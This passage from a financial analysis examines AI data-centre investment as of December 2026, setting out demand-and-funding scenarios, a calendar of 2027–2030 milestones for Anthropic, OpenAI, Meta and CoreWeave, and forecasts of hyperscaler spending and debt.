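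If demand were strong but funding scarce, neoclouds and unprofitable labs would suffer first. A developer might have a customer waiting but lack the money to finish its building. Companies with cash could buy such sites cheaply and rent them out at high prices. Those profits would eventually attract lenders again, so the funding shortage could end without a fall in demand.

Weak demand with plentiful money would look comfortable at first but would probably cause the largest losses. Builders would keep adding capacity that customers didn't need, as American telecoms companies did in the late 1990s. Hyperscalers' guarantees could prolong this overbuilding. Lichtenberg reports that seven large technology companies have made more than $3 trillion of promises that don't appear as debt in their accounts, and that these promises help weaker companies borrow. A lender with a guarantee from Meta has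 less reason to check whether a data centre will have enough customers.

If demand is weak and money is scarce, companies can't pay for the old data centres from revenue or borrow to finish the new ones. Defaults, forced sales and write-downs would follow. Some of the losses could reach the largest American banks, which have almost $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and electricity companies, according to the Fed.

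In early December 2026, demand for computing was strong, and money was plentiful for Alphabet but scarce for CoreWeave. If demand weakened, the change would probably show up first in rents for computing, and months later in the AI labs' accounts.

### Dates to watch from 2027 to 2030

Several events will test whether customers and investors are still willing to pay.

| Date | Event | What to look for |
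|---|---|---|
| January–February 2027 | The four largest spenders discuss their 2027 budgets | Whether the total is above or below about $820bn |
| Early 2027, then April–June | The Bank of England publishes an update, then a full report, on how private markets would cope with a severe shock | Which investors would sell or stop lending |
| By about March 2027 | Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company | Revenue per compute dollar after the third quarter's fall |
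| First half of 2027 | OpenAI's planned share sale | Its accounts, and a valuation above or below $1.25tn |
| By September 2027 | $69.8bn of Anthropic's commitments fall due | Whether revenue has passed $88bn a year |
| October 2027–December 2030 | Another $378bn of Anthropic's commitments falls due | Whether revenue averages at least $134bn a year |
| 2028 and 2029 | Meta starts paying rent in Texas, then in Louisiana | Whether it fills the sites or sublets them |
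| May 2029 | Anthropic's $1.25bn-a-month contract with SpaceX ends | What the next customer pays for the same chips |
| June 2030 | CoreWeave has to repay $2bn of bonds it sold in May 2025 | Whether it can borrow again, and at what rate |
| End of 2030 | OpenAI's five-year plan ends | Whether yearly revenue is near $350bn |

The first budgets for 2027 could show annual growth even if quarterly spending is about to fall. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four companies will spend $205–225 billion in the last quarter of 2026, or $820–900 billion at an annual rate. The true figure may be higher, because Amazon's guidance leaves out finance leases. If their 2027 budgets came to $800 billion, the reported growth would be about 10%, but quarterly spending would have to fall from its level at the end of 2026.

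Fitzgerald expects spending to reach about $1 trillion in 2027, up 37%, after roughly doubling in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet have already said they will spend considerably more in 2027. Phillips reports that Meta put off giving a figure for that year, so Meta's first figure will be the most informative.

OpenAI's prospectus may matter more than its share price. It should show quarterly revenue and computing costs, which would allow the first proper comparison with Anthropic. Anthropic published its prospectus 24 days before it sold shares. If OpenAI sells shares at a valuation of $900 billion, investors are being choosy. If its accounts are sound and it still can't sell shares at any reasonable price, that would be much stronger evidence that money is running out.

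Many repayments won't appear on a calendar of loan maturities, because lenders who accept chips as security usually want to be repaid gradually. A neocloud that borrows $5 billion a year for five years, and repays each loan in equal instalments over five years, must repay $1 billion in the year after the first loan. In the year after the fifth, it must repay $5 billion, as much as it borrowed in each of those years.

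### Does anyone forecast a fall in spending?

In the main published forecasts, spending keeps growing, but more slowly. TrendForce expects it to grow 60% in 2027, and Brill and S&P expect free cash flow to recover by 2029 as spending growth slows. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027 than in 2026, according to Dow Jones. Bloomberg's analysts expect the hyperscalers and neoclouds they follow to invest almost $4.5 trillion over the next three years, or almost $1.5 trillion a year on average, 董 reports.

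Neither these forecasts nor the IMF's collapse scenario gives a probability that spending will fall. Bond prices can be used to estimate roughly how likely an individual borrower is to default. The method that put CoreWeave's chance of default at about 20% a year in October gives about 1.3% a year for a borrower with the average investment-grade spread. Both estimates are probably too high, and neither includes the chance that a healthy company will decide to build less.

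The forecasts of a recovery in 2029 depend on profits growing very quickly. Brill says the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA has risen by $323 billion. Brill also says analysts project EBITDA growth of 30% a year from 2026 to 2029. Suppose the companies have $1 trillion of operating cash in 2027 and spend $1.2 trillion, and spending then grows by 15% a year. If their cash grows by 30% a year, it covers their spending again in 2029. If it grows by 20% a year, they need outside money until 2032.
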